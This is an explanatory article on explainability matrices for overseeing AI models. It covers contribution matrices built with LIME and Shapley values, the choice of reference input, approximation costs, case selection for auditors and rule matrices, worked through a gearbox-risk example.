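# Explainability matrices for AI models and their use in overseeing mission-critical decisions

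## What an explainability matrix is

An explainability matrix is a table that shows why an artificial-intelligence model produces its outputs, or which explanation of those outputs a particular person needs. A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, such as sensor readings into a risk score or a scan into a diagnosis, using a rule learned from past data. In a large neural network, that rule consists of millions or billions of numbers, and a person can't tell from reading them why the model labelled one scan "malignant" and not the next. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining such models, and a matrix is one way to present the results to the people responsible for a model's use.

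The need is greatest for mission-critical decisions, those whose failure stops an organisation's essential work or causes serious harm. One example is whether to keep a power station's turbine running. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, gives medical diagnosis and terrorism detection as cases in which acting on a prediction out of blind faith could be catastrophic.

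### A term without a standard definition

No standards body appears to have defined "explainability matrix". ISO and IEC, which jointly issue international standards for information technology, published the technical specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* in September 2025. It defines explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for the system's behaviour, and its introduction notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. A draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 defines 30 terms, but the matrix is not among them. The engineering association IEEE approved a guide to explainable AI in February 2024. Its stated scope includes definitions, types of method and the evaluation of their performance, but does not mention a matrix.

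Some official documents contain similar tools. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a page by an ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 working group, has a table that relates characteristics of trustworthy AI to the standards that discuss them. The table helps people who write standards, but it does not explain any model. The *AI Explainability Template* from the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics is a form for state agencies, with fields for each feature's contribution to an individual decision, for record keeping and for version control. Although it is a form rather than a matrix, it could hold much of what an explainability matrix might contain.

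The term "explainability matrix" has a precise meaning in work on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films, songs or goods. *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (Damak, Khenissi and Nasraoui, 2021) defines it as a table with one row per user and one column per item, following an earlier method, Explainable Matrix Factorization. Each cell is a number between 0 and 1, the share of the most similar items that the user has already watched, bought or clicked on. If a film has ten such neighbours and a subscriber has watched four, the cell is 0.4, and the service could recommend the film on the grounds that the subscriber liked similar ones. The matrix is computed before training and used to weight it, so that the finished system tends to rank explainable items higher. Because each cell records how good a reason exists for recommending an item before any model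 has recommended it, the matrix is poorly suited to oversight, which involves finding out what an existing model does.

### Features, explanations and the people who need them

A feature is one input quantity that a model uses, such as a temperature reading or the presence of a word in a document. Many explanations consist of statements about features, such as which ones raised or lowered the score.

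Explanations differ in how much they cover. A local explanation covers one output, such as why the model refused a particular loan application. A global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, such as which features generally lead to refusals. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, observes that local explanations depend heavily on how much time and knowledge the recipient has and what is at stake in the decision. Global explanations depend less on these circumstances, since nobody is waiting to act on one case.

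Explanations also differ in where they come from. Some models are simple enough to read directly, such as a decision tree, which works through a series of if-then choices. For other models, people rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training. Most explanations of neural networks are post-hoc, and because the method is separate from the model, it can be wrong about the model.

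Discussions of oversight often involve two groups, operators and auditors. An operator, such as a clinician who sees a risk score or an engineer who receives an alarm, acts on, overrides or passes on a model's individual outputs. An auditor examines a model as a whole, before or after use, on behalf of an organisation, a regulator or a court. ISO/IEC list AI users and AI auditors as separate stakeholders, and CERRE likewise puts human operators in one group and judges, regulators and auditors in another. This division corresponds fairly well to Ribeiro and colleagues' distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model enough to deploy it. Someone can reasonably do either without the other; for instance, a generally sound model may be wrong about a particular patient.

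*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) combines these pieces in a formal definition. It treats an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and purpose. A model counts as explainable if at least one such representation describes it accurately, uses a language the audience understands and meets the purpose. A representation must meet all three conditions, which rules out an accurate account that the operator cannot read or a readable one that misdescribes the model.

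### Four kinds of table

The tables in the literature fall into at least four kinds. Some researchers already use the term "contribution matrix", but the other names in the table are labels chosen for convenience.

| Kind | One row for each | One column for each | A cell holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution matrix | case | feature | the feature's share in the model's output for that case |
| Rule matrix | decision rule | feature | the condition that the rule sets on the feature |
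| Influence matrix | input or internal component | component or output | how strongly the one affects the other |
| Audience-purpose matrix | group of people | reason for explaining | the explanation that the group needs |

*Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) builds a contribution matrix for a model that sorts written reports into classes and can decline to answer. The rows are reports and the columns are words. Each cell adds up the weights that a local explanation gave to each occurrence of the word in that report, so a word that appears twice, with weights 0.2 and 0.1, gets 0.3. Each row is a local explanation, and the whole table gives some view of the model's general behaviour. Other researchers have built the same kind of table, which is called an "explanation matrix" in LIME and a "contribution matrix" in *Human Understandable Explanation Extraction for Black-box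 Classification Models Based on Matrix Factorization* (2017).

The cells of a rule matrix hold conditions. For example, if a lender's model contains the rule "approve if income exceeds 30,000 and there are fewer than two missed payments", that rule's row would have "> 30,000" under income and "< 2" under missed payments. The cell under age would be blank because the rule sets no condition on age. ExMatrix is a published method of this kind, and *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes its use on a model made of many decision trees.

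The cells of an influence matrix describe connections within a network. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) uses one that divides each output of a neural network among the inputs, so that every column adds up to 1. With three inputs, the column for one output might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the network's score for that output is 10, multiplying the column by the score gives 7 points to the first input, 2 to the second and 1 to the third. Researchers who study language models use similar matrices to record how internal components affect one another.

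The audience-purpose matrix is quite different. In CERRE's version, the cell in the "human operator" row and the "evaluating individual results" column reads "local". The matrix contains no numbers, and filling it in doesn't require access to the model. In the terms of *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, it specifies the audience and the purpose, whereas the other three kinds of table represent the model. An organisation that oversees a risky system probably needs both. Because they share a name, a buyer who asks a supplier for "an explainability matrix" could receive either a spreadsheet with a thousand rows or a one-page planning chart.

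### Why a table suits oversight

People also explain models with charts, highlighted images and paragraphs of text, which are often easier to take in for a single case. A table becomes useful when there are many cases or many readers. An auditor can sort a contribution matrix by one column to see which decisions depended most on a feature such as a patient's postcode. After a supplier retrains the model, the auditor can compute the table again for the same cases and compare the two cell by cell. The organisation can file the table with the model's version number and return to it after an accident. If there are too many rows to read, the auditor can draw a sample. Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME's matrix partly for this purpose, and used it to choose a small, varied set of cases for a person to inspect.

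A table of numbers also allows calculations that would be impossible on separate explanations. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* describes a way to compress each report's row into two coordinates, plot every report as a point and colour the points by their true and predicted classes. Reports with similar explanations then appear close together, and a cluster of errors with a common cause may stand out. The 2017 paper on contribution matrices breaks the table into a few recurring patterns for a similar purpose.

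Ribeiro and colleagues point out that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if every weight is shown. *Melody* (2020) therefore requires a table in which most cells are zero. The classifier study removes every word whose total weight across all reports falls below a threshold, which the researchers set by trial. These measures are sensible, but they mean that somebody has decided which columns the auditor will never see. According to CERRE, there will always be a conflict between making an explanation easy to understand and making it accurate and complete.

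An auditor can sort an explainability matrix, compare it with last year's, file it and sample it, but none of these steps will reveal whether its entries misdescribe the model. The matrix's usefulness for mission-critical decisions therefore depends on whether those entries are accurate.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts it first among the five criteria in its AI explainability scorecard and contrasts what a model did with what people wish it had done. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces a person, whether or not it is faithful.

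An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. If a photograph of a wolf came with the explanation "wolf, because of the long muzzle and grey coat", most people would accept it, since that is how they would recognise a wolf themselves. An operator who relied on that explanation would have no warning that the classifier would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf.

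An explanation can also seem implausible and still be accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one message, the explanation listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier could exploit it. A reader who judged the explanation by its plausibility would make the mistake of discarding it and keeping the model.

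The wording of standards leaves room for the confusion. The March 2025 draft from ISO/IEC separates a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision process, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose the decision and assumes nothing about what affected the process. This is close to the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations, except that a justification has to be sufficient, while a plausible explanation only has to persuade. Under the draft, either a rationale or a justification counts as an explanation once someone has expressed it in a form that humans can understand. A supplier could therefore deliver a table full of justifications and correctly call them explanations, even if the auditor learned nothing about the model from them.

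An explanation can be more or less faithful to a model. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, and they ask only that it match the model's behaviour near the case in question. How far from the case the match must hold depends on the decision. Tests of faithfulness have to compare the explanation with the model itself, because asking readers whether they find a table convincing measures its plausibility.

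### The gearbox example

That comparison is hard with a real neural network, because nobody can read off what it computes. It is easy with an invented model that fits on one line. Suppose a model scores the risk that a gearbox will fail, from three yes/no features that take the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- V: is the vibration high?
- T: is the oil temperature high?
- A: is the gearbox old?

The model computes its score f as

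f = 0.1 + 0.5V + 0.2T + 0.2VT

The last term multiplies V by T, so it adds 0.2 only when vibration and oil temperature are both high. The model also receives age, A, but the formula does not use it, so changing A never changes the score. The cases are four gearboxes.

| Case | V | T | A | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

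An operator sees these rows one at a time and has to decide whether to stop the machine, for instance at a score of 0.6. An auditor uses all four rows to judge whether the plant should be using the model at all.

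## Matrices of feature contributions

A contribution matrix for the four gearboxes has the same rows and columns as the table of cases, but each cell gives the feature's share of the score instead of the feature's value. Most cells are easy to fill in. Gearbox 2 has high vibration and cool oil, so vibration accounts for everything the formula adds to the starting value of 0.1. Gearbox 1 is harder because the last term adds 0.2 for vibration and temperature together. Any method for filling in the matrix needs a rule for dividing that 0.2, and the two best-known methods, LIME and Shapley values, use different rules.

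### A row from LIME

LIME needs no access to a model's inner workings. It feeds the model altered copies of a case, records the outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. The reasoning is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be nearly linear around a single case. The linear model's coefficients become that case's row in the matrix.

Ribeiro and colleagues use the matrix's columns for yes/no components that a person can recognise, such as the presence of a word or an image patch, even if the model itself uses features that are harder to interpret. This choice limits what the matrix can express. In their example, a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", but no patch accounts for that label because the tone is the same throughout the picture.

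LIME then switches off randomly chosen components and runs the model on each altered copy. Gearbox 1 has two components, high vibration and high temperature, so it has only four versions. The score is 1.0 for the unchanged case, 0.6 with vibration alone, 0.3 with temperature alone, and 0.1 with neither.

Copies that stay close to the original count for more. The weight of a copy z is

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

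where D is the distance between the copy and the original case, and σ is a width that the user sets. Suppose the width is such that each switched-off feature cuts the weight to a quarter. The unchanged case then has weight 1, the two copies with one change have weight 0.25 each, and the copy with two changes has weight 0.0625.

The last step is the fit. LIME looks for the linear model g that makes the weighted squared error as small as possible:

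L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

For gearbox 1 the best fit is g = −0.028 + 0.66V + 0.36T, so the row is (0.66, 0.36, 0). This equation gives 0.992 for the unchanged case, which is close to the model's output. For the copy with both features switched off, it gives −0.028, while the model gives 0.1. The error is largest where the weight is smallest, as intended.

The row depends on the width σ, and nothing in the gearbox model determines what σ should be. If σ is so large that all four copies count equally, the row is (0.6, 0.3, 0). As σ shrinks, the row approaches (0.7, 0.4, 0). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME's choice of weights as heuristic and shows that it can lead to unintuitive results.

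For texts and images, Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of non-zero cells in a row to K. Lasso selects the K features by penalising large coefficients until most of them become zero, and an ordinary least-squares fit then sets their weights. With K = 1, the row for gearbox 1 would keep its vibration weight, but its temperature weight would become zero. An operator would see (0.66, 0, 0), which is easy to read but leaves out a feature that affected the score. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the fit's error can be estimated from the same altered copies and shown to the user. Storing that estimate beside every row seems wise, because the weights alone don't show how good the fit is.

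### Shapley values

The second method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee applied it to predictions under the name SHAP, with features in place of players.

The calculation starts from a reference input, which stands for a case with nothing to explain. One feature at a time switches from its reference value to its value in the case, and each switch changes the output by some amount. The size of the change can depend on which features switched earlier, so the Shapley value is a feature's average effect over all possible orders. Written as a formula, the value for feature i is

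φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the case's values and the others have their reference values. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

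For gearbox 1, the reference is (0, 0, 0), a new gearbox with low vibration and cool oil. Vibration adds 0.5 if it switches before temperature and 0.7 if it switches after, because it then also activates the last term of the formula. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the vibration cell is 0.6. Temperature adds 0.2 before vibration and 0.4 after it, so its cell is 0.3. Age adds nothing in any order. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

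| Case | V | T | A | Row total | Output minus reference output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 − 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 − 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 − 0.1 |

The last two columns always agree. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) identifies it as a difference between SHAP and the original LIME. The LIME row for gearbox 1 adds up to 1.02. A matching total is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence that the individual cells are right, since assigning 0.45 each to vibration and temperature would also give 0.9.

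Lundberg and Lee show that two further properties rule out such alternatives. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the case gets zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature's effect on the output rises or stays the same whatever the other features are, the value in that feature's cell does not fall. Once "absent" is defined, only Shapley values have all three properties among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects.

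Consistency matters when an auditor compares two versions of a model. Suppose a supplier retrains the gearbox model and the temperature cell for gearbox 1 drops. If both values are exact and use the same reference, the auditor can infer that temperature lost some of its effect in at least one combination with the other features. The auditor cannot infer this from LIME's cells.

### The reference input

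The choice of reference can substantially change a row of the matrix. Engineers at a plant in a hot country might regard hot oil as normal and choose (0, 1, 0) as the reference, a new gearbox with low vibration and hot oil, for which the model gives 0.3. Gearbox 1 differs from this reference only in its vibration, so its row becomes (0.7, 0, 0). The temperature cell falls from 0.3 to 0, although neither the model nor the gearbox has changed.

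A third option is to use each of the four gearboxes in turn as the reference and average the results. This is closer to how SHAP works in practice, where the starting point is the model's average output. The table shows the row for gearbox 1 in all three versions.

| Reference | Reference output | V | T | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
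| Average over the four gearboxes | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0 |

All three rows are correct because each accounts for gearbox 1's higher score relative to a different baseline. The baseline is a healthy, cool gearbox in the first row, a healthy, hot one in the second, and the average of the group in the third. An operator who sees only the second row could easily take the zero under temperature to mean that cooling the oil would not help, when it would lower the score from 1.0 to 0.6.

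*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common references: a row of zeros, the average of the data, samples from the training data, and references built for one kind of input, such as a blurred image. Gradient-based methods often use zeros by default. Zeros suit the gearbox because 0 means "no" for each of its features. For a sensor that reports pressure in bars, zero may describe a machine that could not be running.

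When the reference is a whole data set, the analyst must also choose how to fill in the absent features. One way is to draw their values from the data regardless of the features already fixed. The other is to draw only values that occur together with those features. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two methods agree only when the features are independent, which sensor readings from one machine seldom are.

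For a mission-critical system, somebody has to choose the reference deliberately and record it. The engineers who run the machine are probably better placed to do this than the supplier, since choosing the reference means deciding what normal operation looks like. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a difference between two years' matrices comes from the model or from the reference.

### Approximations

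Three features have only eight subsets, so exact Shapley values can be calculated by hand. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, reaching about a million for twenty features and over a billion for thirty, and the model has to produce an output for each subset. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. Most sizable published Shapley matrices therefore contain approximations or rely on a shortcut for one type of model.

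KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model. It uses LIME's procedure of altering the case and fitting a line, but with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. A copy in which s of the M features keep the case's values has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways of choosing s features out of M. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, so the line has to match the model exactly at the reference and at the case itself. With 15 features, a copy that keeps just one feature counts 1,716 times as much as a copy that keeps seven. Copies at either extreme show most clearly what a feature does alone, or what its removal does to an otherwise complete case. LIME's weights, by contrast, simply shrink with distance from the case.

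The gearbox example shows why this works. Age has no effect, so it can be left out. The line has to give 0.1 at the reference and 1.0 at gearbox 1, so the other two coefficients must add up to 0.9. On their own, the copies with one feature each would give 0.5 for vibration and 0.2 for temperature, which is 0.2 short of that total. Both copies have the same weight, so the squared error is smallest when each coefficient gets half of the missing 0.2. This gives 0.6 for vibration and 0.3 for temperature, as before.

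When there are many features, KernelSHAP runs the model on only a sample of the copies. It also usually assumes that the features are independent, so that it can fill in absent ones without modelling how they vary together. Lundberg and Lee present this assumption as an optional simplification, but a reader cannot tell from the finished matrix whether the supplier made it.

TreeSHAP is much faster but works only for decision trees and for models that add up the outputs of many trees, though these are common for tables of measurements. The algorithm goes down each tree once and tracks what proportion of all feature subsets would end up in each leaf, so it doesn't have to go through the subsets one by one. According to *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), the running time grows with T × L × D², which does not include the number of features. T is the number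 of trees, L the number of leaves in a tree and D its depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, the product is about 230,000.

An earlier paper on the same algorithm, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), compares it with older methods that follow a case's path through the tree. Those methods in effect use a single order, the one in which the tree tests the features. If a tree for the gearbox tested vibration first, temperature would get 0.4 for gearbox 1, but if it tested temperature first, temperature would get 0.2. Two trees that give identical scores could therefore have different rows, which could confuse an auditor.

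### Reading down the columns

An auditor usually starts with the columns of the matrix rather than the single row an operator needs. The simplest summary of a column is the average absolute value of its cells. In the gearbox matrix with reference (0, 0, 0), this average is 0.275 for vibration, 0.125 for temperature and 0 for age. The zero for age matters because a plant might have bought the model believing that it accounted for wear.

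The signs must be removed before adding up a column because positive and negative contributions cancel. If the reference is the average over the same gearboxes that make up the rows, the signed contributions in every column add up to exactly zero, however strongly the feature affects the scores.

Column averages also hide rare effects. If temperature contributed 0.3 to the score of one gearbox in a thousand and nothing to the rest, its average would be 0.0003. Temperature would then come near the bottom of a ranking by average, even though that one gearbox may be the one that fails. An auditor of a mission-critical system should therefore look at the largest cell in each column as well as the average.

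A single ranking of features also loses information in a more subtle way when different groups of cases depend on different features. *Melody* gives the example of an animal classifier that relies on eyes to recognise many cats and on ears to recognise many dogs. A single ranking would mix the two. The method instead sorts rows and columns into blocks, so that cases with similar explanations are grouped with the features that explain them.

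Summarizing the matrix in blocks can also distort individual values. In an example with four cases and four features, *Melody* compresses the table to two groups of cases and two groups of features. Reconstructing the table from these groups changes one cell from 0 to 0.067 and another from 0.2 to 0.267. Someone who read only the summary would credit a feature with an effect on a case where it had none. The method tries to keep such losses small, and its interface lets the user go back to individual cases.

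Adamczewski, Harder and Park (2020), in *Bayesian Importance of Features (BIF)*, build a matrix of cases by features in which each row consists of positive numbers that add up to 1 rather than to a score. The method also measures the uncertainty of each cell, which LIME and SHAP do not do in their basic form. But a row must add up to 1 even for a case like gearbox 4, where no feature moves the score away from the reference. An auditor has to check that the cells of two suppliers' matrices are in the same units before comparing them.

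### Choosing which cases to inspect

An auditor can use averages to decide where to look, but someone still has to examine individual cases, and there is rarely time for more than a few. Ribeiro and colleagues designed a procedure called submodular pick to choose which cases to examine. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, class it as a global explanation because the chosen cases are supposed to represent the whole model.

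The procedure takes the matrix W, with all minus signs removed, and gives each column j an importance

Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ )

The square root keeps one dominant feature from drowning out the others, since a column with a hundred times the total gets only ten times the importance. A set of cases V then has the coverage

c(V) = the sum of Iⱼ over every column j that is non-zero in at least one case in V

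The aim is to find the set of at most B cases with the highest coverage, where B is the number of cases the auditor is willing to read. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so a greedy procedure repeatedly adds the case that increases coverage the most, stopping after B cases. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

With reference (0, 0, 0), the vibration column of the gearbox matrix sums to 1.1 and has importance 1.05. The temperature column sums to 0.5 and has importance 0.71. Gearbox 1 has non-zero cells in both columns and covers 1.76, gearbox 2 covers 1.05, gearbox 3 covers 0.71 and gearbox 4 covers 0. An auditor who can review only one case would get gearbox 1, a sensible choice because it is the only case in which the two features act together.

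The choice of which gearbox to audit also depends on the reference, as the cells do. With (0, 1, 0) as the reference, the rows are (0.7, 0, 0), (0.6, −0.3, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, −0.2, 0). Only gearbox 2 has two nonzero cells, so an auditor following the procedure would examine it instead.

The coverage formula has another weakness when the matrix comes from SHAP. A cell of 0.001 covers its column as fully as a cell of 0.6. LIME's limit on the number of features removes most small cells, but Shapley values for a real model are rarely exactly zero. The first case the procedure picks may then cover every column, so further picks would add nothing. To avoid this, someone would have to choose a threshold and set smaller cells to zero before running the procedure.

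Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure on the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". Its 94% accuracy on held-out messages had looked convincing because those messages came from the same newsgroups and had the same quirks. For a fresh test, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects, Christianity and atheism. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second classifier, trained after they had removed many of the misleading words, scored lower on the newsgroup messages, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. Choosing between the two by held-out accuracy would therefore have favored the one that did worse on the web pages.

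The researchers then asked people without machine-learning expertise to choose between the two classifiers after reading explanations of six messages, with six words per explanation. Most chose correctly, and they did so more often when submodular pick selected the messages than when the messages were random. In another experiment, volunteers marked words that a classifier should ignore. After three rounds, which took under eleven minutes in total, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

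These experiments date from 2016 and used a small classifier that counted words. They still show clearly what a contribution matrix can reveal, but their matrices were easy to check. Each column was an ordinary word, so anybody could judge whether it should affect the classification. If the columns were sensor readings, it would take an expert to see that the pressure at one valve should not influence a turbine alarm.

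### Patterns across the whole matrix

Factorisation approximates a large matrix as the product of two smaller ones. One holds a few recurring patterns of contributions, and the other records how much of each pattern every case contains. Two patterns, "vibration" and "temperature", are enough for the gearbox matrix. Gearbox 1's contributions are 0.6 times the vibration pattern plus 0.3 times the temperature pattern.

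*Human Understandable Explanation Extraction for Black-box Classification Models Based on Matrix Factorization*, by Jaedeok Kim and Jingoo Seo of Samsung Electronics, applies this to models that diagnose faults and classify measurements. In the usual layout, the matrix columns would be statements such as "alcohol is at most 12.85", and LIME supplies the values in the cells. Kim and Seo separate positive contributions from negative ones because their factorisation works only with non-negative numbers. This restriction makes the patterns easier to read, since they can add to one another but not cancel out. Dropping the small entries from each pattern turns it into a condition.

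For 178 wines from three origins, the condition for the first origin was alcohol above 12.85 and proline, an amino acid, above 755. Kim and Seo checked how well such conditions reproduced the model's classifications, using the F1 score, which is 1 for complete agreement. The scores were 0.92 to 0.94 for the wines, 0.79 to 0.83 for faults in a mobile-phone network and 0.72 to 0.87 for skin diseases. At the lowest scores, the conditions miss or misplace many of the model's decisions. Kim and Seo also report that the network conditions were almost the same as a guideline written by human experts. This match is reassuring about the model if the conditions describe it well, but the F1 score is better evidence of that than the match itself.

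Principal component analysis, a related technique, finds the directions in which the rows differ most. In the gearbox matrix, the first direction is almost entirely vibration (a weight of 0.99, against 0.17 for temperature) and accounts for 84% of the variation between rows.

*Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* examines a model that classifies cancer pathology reports for two US state registries. The model had to be at least 97% accurate, and to reach that level it abstained from naming the tumour type in 78% of reports. To find out why, Sayera Dhaubhadel and colleagues built matrices for about 13,000 lung-cancer reports and as many breast-cancer reports. Most of the signal lay in the first two components, which they used as coordinates to plot the reports.

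In the lung-cancer plot, the classified reports spread out from the centre in three rays, one each for the words "adenocarcinoma", "squamous" and "small". Reports on a ray contained evidence for only one cancer type, while those just beside a ray contained evidence for two. Errors occurred in both groups, and their position suggested their cause. If a misclassified report lay exactly on a ray, its text supported the model's answer, and the registry's label had probably come from another document. If it lay beside a ray, the text itself was contradictory. The researchers read all 29 reports that the model had wrongly classified as squamous cell carcinoma, and what they found supported this interpretation.

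The choice of columns also limited the plot. "Small cell" and "non-small cell" carcinoma are different diagnoses, but both contain the word "small", so a matrix with one column per word has trouble separating them. Dhaubhadel and colleagues add that they have not yet shown that acting on these findings improves the model.

### Cost and repeatability

A matrix with thousands of rows takes thousands of explanations, so the time per row determines which methods are practical. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain one output of a model with 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. They needed about ten minutes to explain one output of a large image classifier. Computers are faster now, but models have also grown.

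Faster estimates are less repeatable. LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP both rely on random draws, so two runs on the same case give slightly different rows. Suppose someone estimates the temperature cell of gearbox 1 by drawing orders at random, and each order gives 0.2 or 0.4 with equal probability. After 25 orders the typical error is 0.02, and halving it takes 100 orders. The problem grows with the number of features, because each added feature doubles the number of possible copies. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) argue in *An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* that random copies therefore become inadequate, since too few resemble the original closely enough to be informative. Their method trains a second network to choose better copies. It also produces a separate column of weights for each class the model can predict, so a single case has its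 own matrix.

In the pathology study, Dhaubhadel and colleagues found that LIME's default of 5,000 copies gave explanations that changed from run to run on reports of up to 3,000 words, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the method to be fairly robust to sampling noise. Stable results required about 50,000 copies, which took roughly 80 hours of computing for 1,000 reports. At that rate, one matrix of 13,000 reports would take more than a month. Dhaubhadel's team found SHAP too slow as well.

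A method called gradient × input took 50 minutes for 1,000 reports. It multiplies each input by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. It uses no random sampling, so it gives the same result every time. If the yes/no features are treated as continuous, the rates for gearbox 1 are 0.7 for vibration and 0.4 for temperature. The resulting row can be compared with the rows from the other methods.

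| Method, for gearbox 1 | V | T | A | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, reference (0, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| LIME, with the weights used above | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Gradient × input | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 |

Gradient × input overshoots because it counts the shared 0.2 twice, once for each feature. The three methods agree on the ranking here, and Dhaubhadel and colleagues likewise report that their less computationally demanding explanations compared well with LIME's. Agreement on the ranking is enough for sorting reports into groups, but not for a rule such as "send the case to an engineer if temperature contributes more than 0.35", because LIME and gradient × input would trigger that rule for gearbox 1 and Shapley values would not.

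Sarpong and Commey conclude from their survey of 105 works that every method of this kind relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For a contribution matrix that will support decisions about a dangerous machine, the calculations above suggest reporting at least the method, the reference, the treatment of absent features, the number of samples and, for LIME, the width σ. It also helps to compute the matrix twice for the same model before comparing it with last year's. If the temperature cell changes by 0.02 between two runs on an unchanged model, a change of 0.02 after retraining does not justify contacting the supplier.

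## Matrices of decision rules

A contribution matrix divides a score among features, but an operator has to act on a decision, such as stopping the machine. A rule matrix describes the decision directly, with one if-then rule per row. If the plant stops every gearbox whose score reaches 0.6, two rules reproduce all the model's decisions.

| Rule | V | T | A | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | | | stop |
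| 2 | low | | | keep running |

Each row shows when a rule applies, and each column shows which rules depend on a feature. The age column is blank, as expected. The temperature column is also blank because, although hot oil raises every score, it never raises one from below 0.6 to above it. In the contribution matrix, temperature accounted for 0.3 of gearbox 1's score. The two matrices are consistent because the contribution matrix describes the score, while the rule matrix describes the decision that the plant bases on it.

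Suppose the plant raises the threshold to 0.8, so the model stops only gearbox 1. A consultant who cannot see the formula fits two rules to the model's decisions and arrives at the same two rows. Those rows are wrong about gearbox 2, which has high vibration but cool oil and scores 0.6. This matrix looks the same as the exact one, so a reader has to know whether somebody copied the rules from the model or fitted them to its outputs.

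### Rules copied from a random forest

Each path through a decision tree, from the first test to a final answer, called a leaf, is a rule. A random forest consists of many such trees, each trained on a random selection of the cases or features, and its answer is a vote among them. *Random Forest interpretability* (Popolin Neto, 2022) describes ExMatrix, a program that Popolin Neto and Fernando Paulovich introduced in 2020 to turn a forest's paths into a matrix.

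A path may test the same feature several times, so ExMatrix merges the tests into one interval. If a path requires vibration above 2, above 5 and at most 9, the cell holds the interval from 5 to 9. If the path sets no limit on one side, ExMatrix uses the smallest or largest value in the data, which could mislead an operator. For example, if a rule requires only vibration above 5 and the highest reading in the data is 12, the bar in the cell ends at 12, but the forest would still apply the rule to a reading of 40, perhaps from a broken sensor.

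Each rule also has a certainty, the probability that its leaf assigns to each possible answer, and a coverage, the share of training cases with the answer it predicts that satisfy the rule. In a small forest that identifies iris species, one rule classifies a flower as versicolor if its sepals are longer than 6.15 cm and its petals are between 0.75 and 1.75 cm wide. The rule's certainty for versicolor is 83%, and it covers 10 of the 35 versicolor flowers in the training data.

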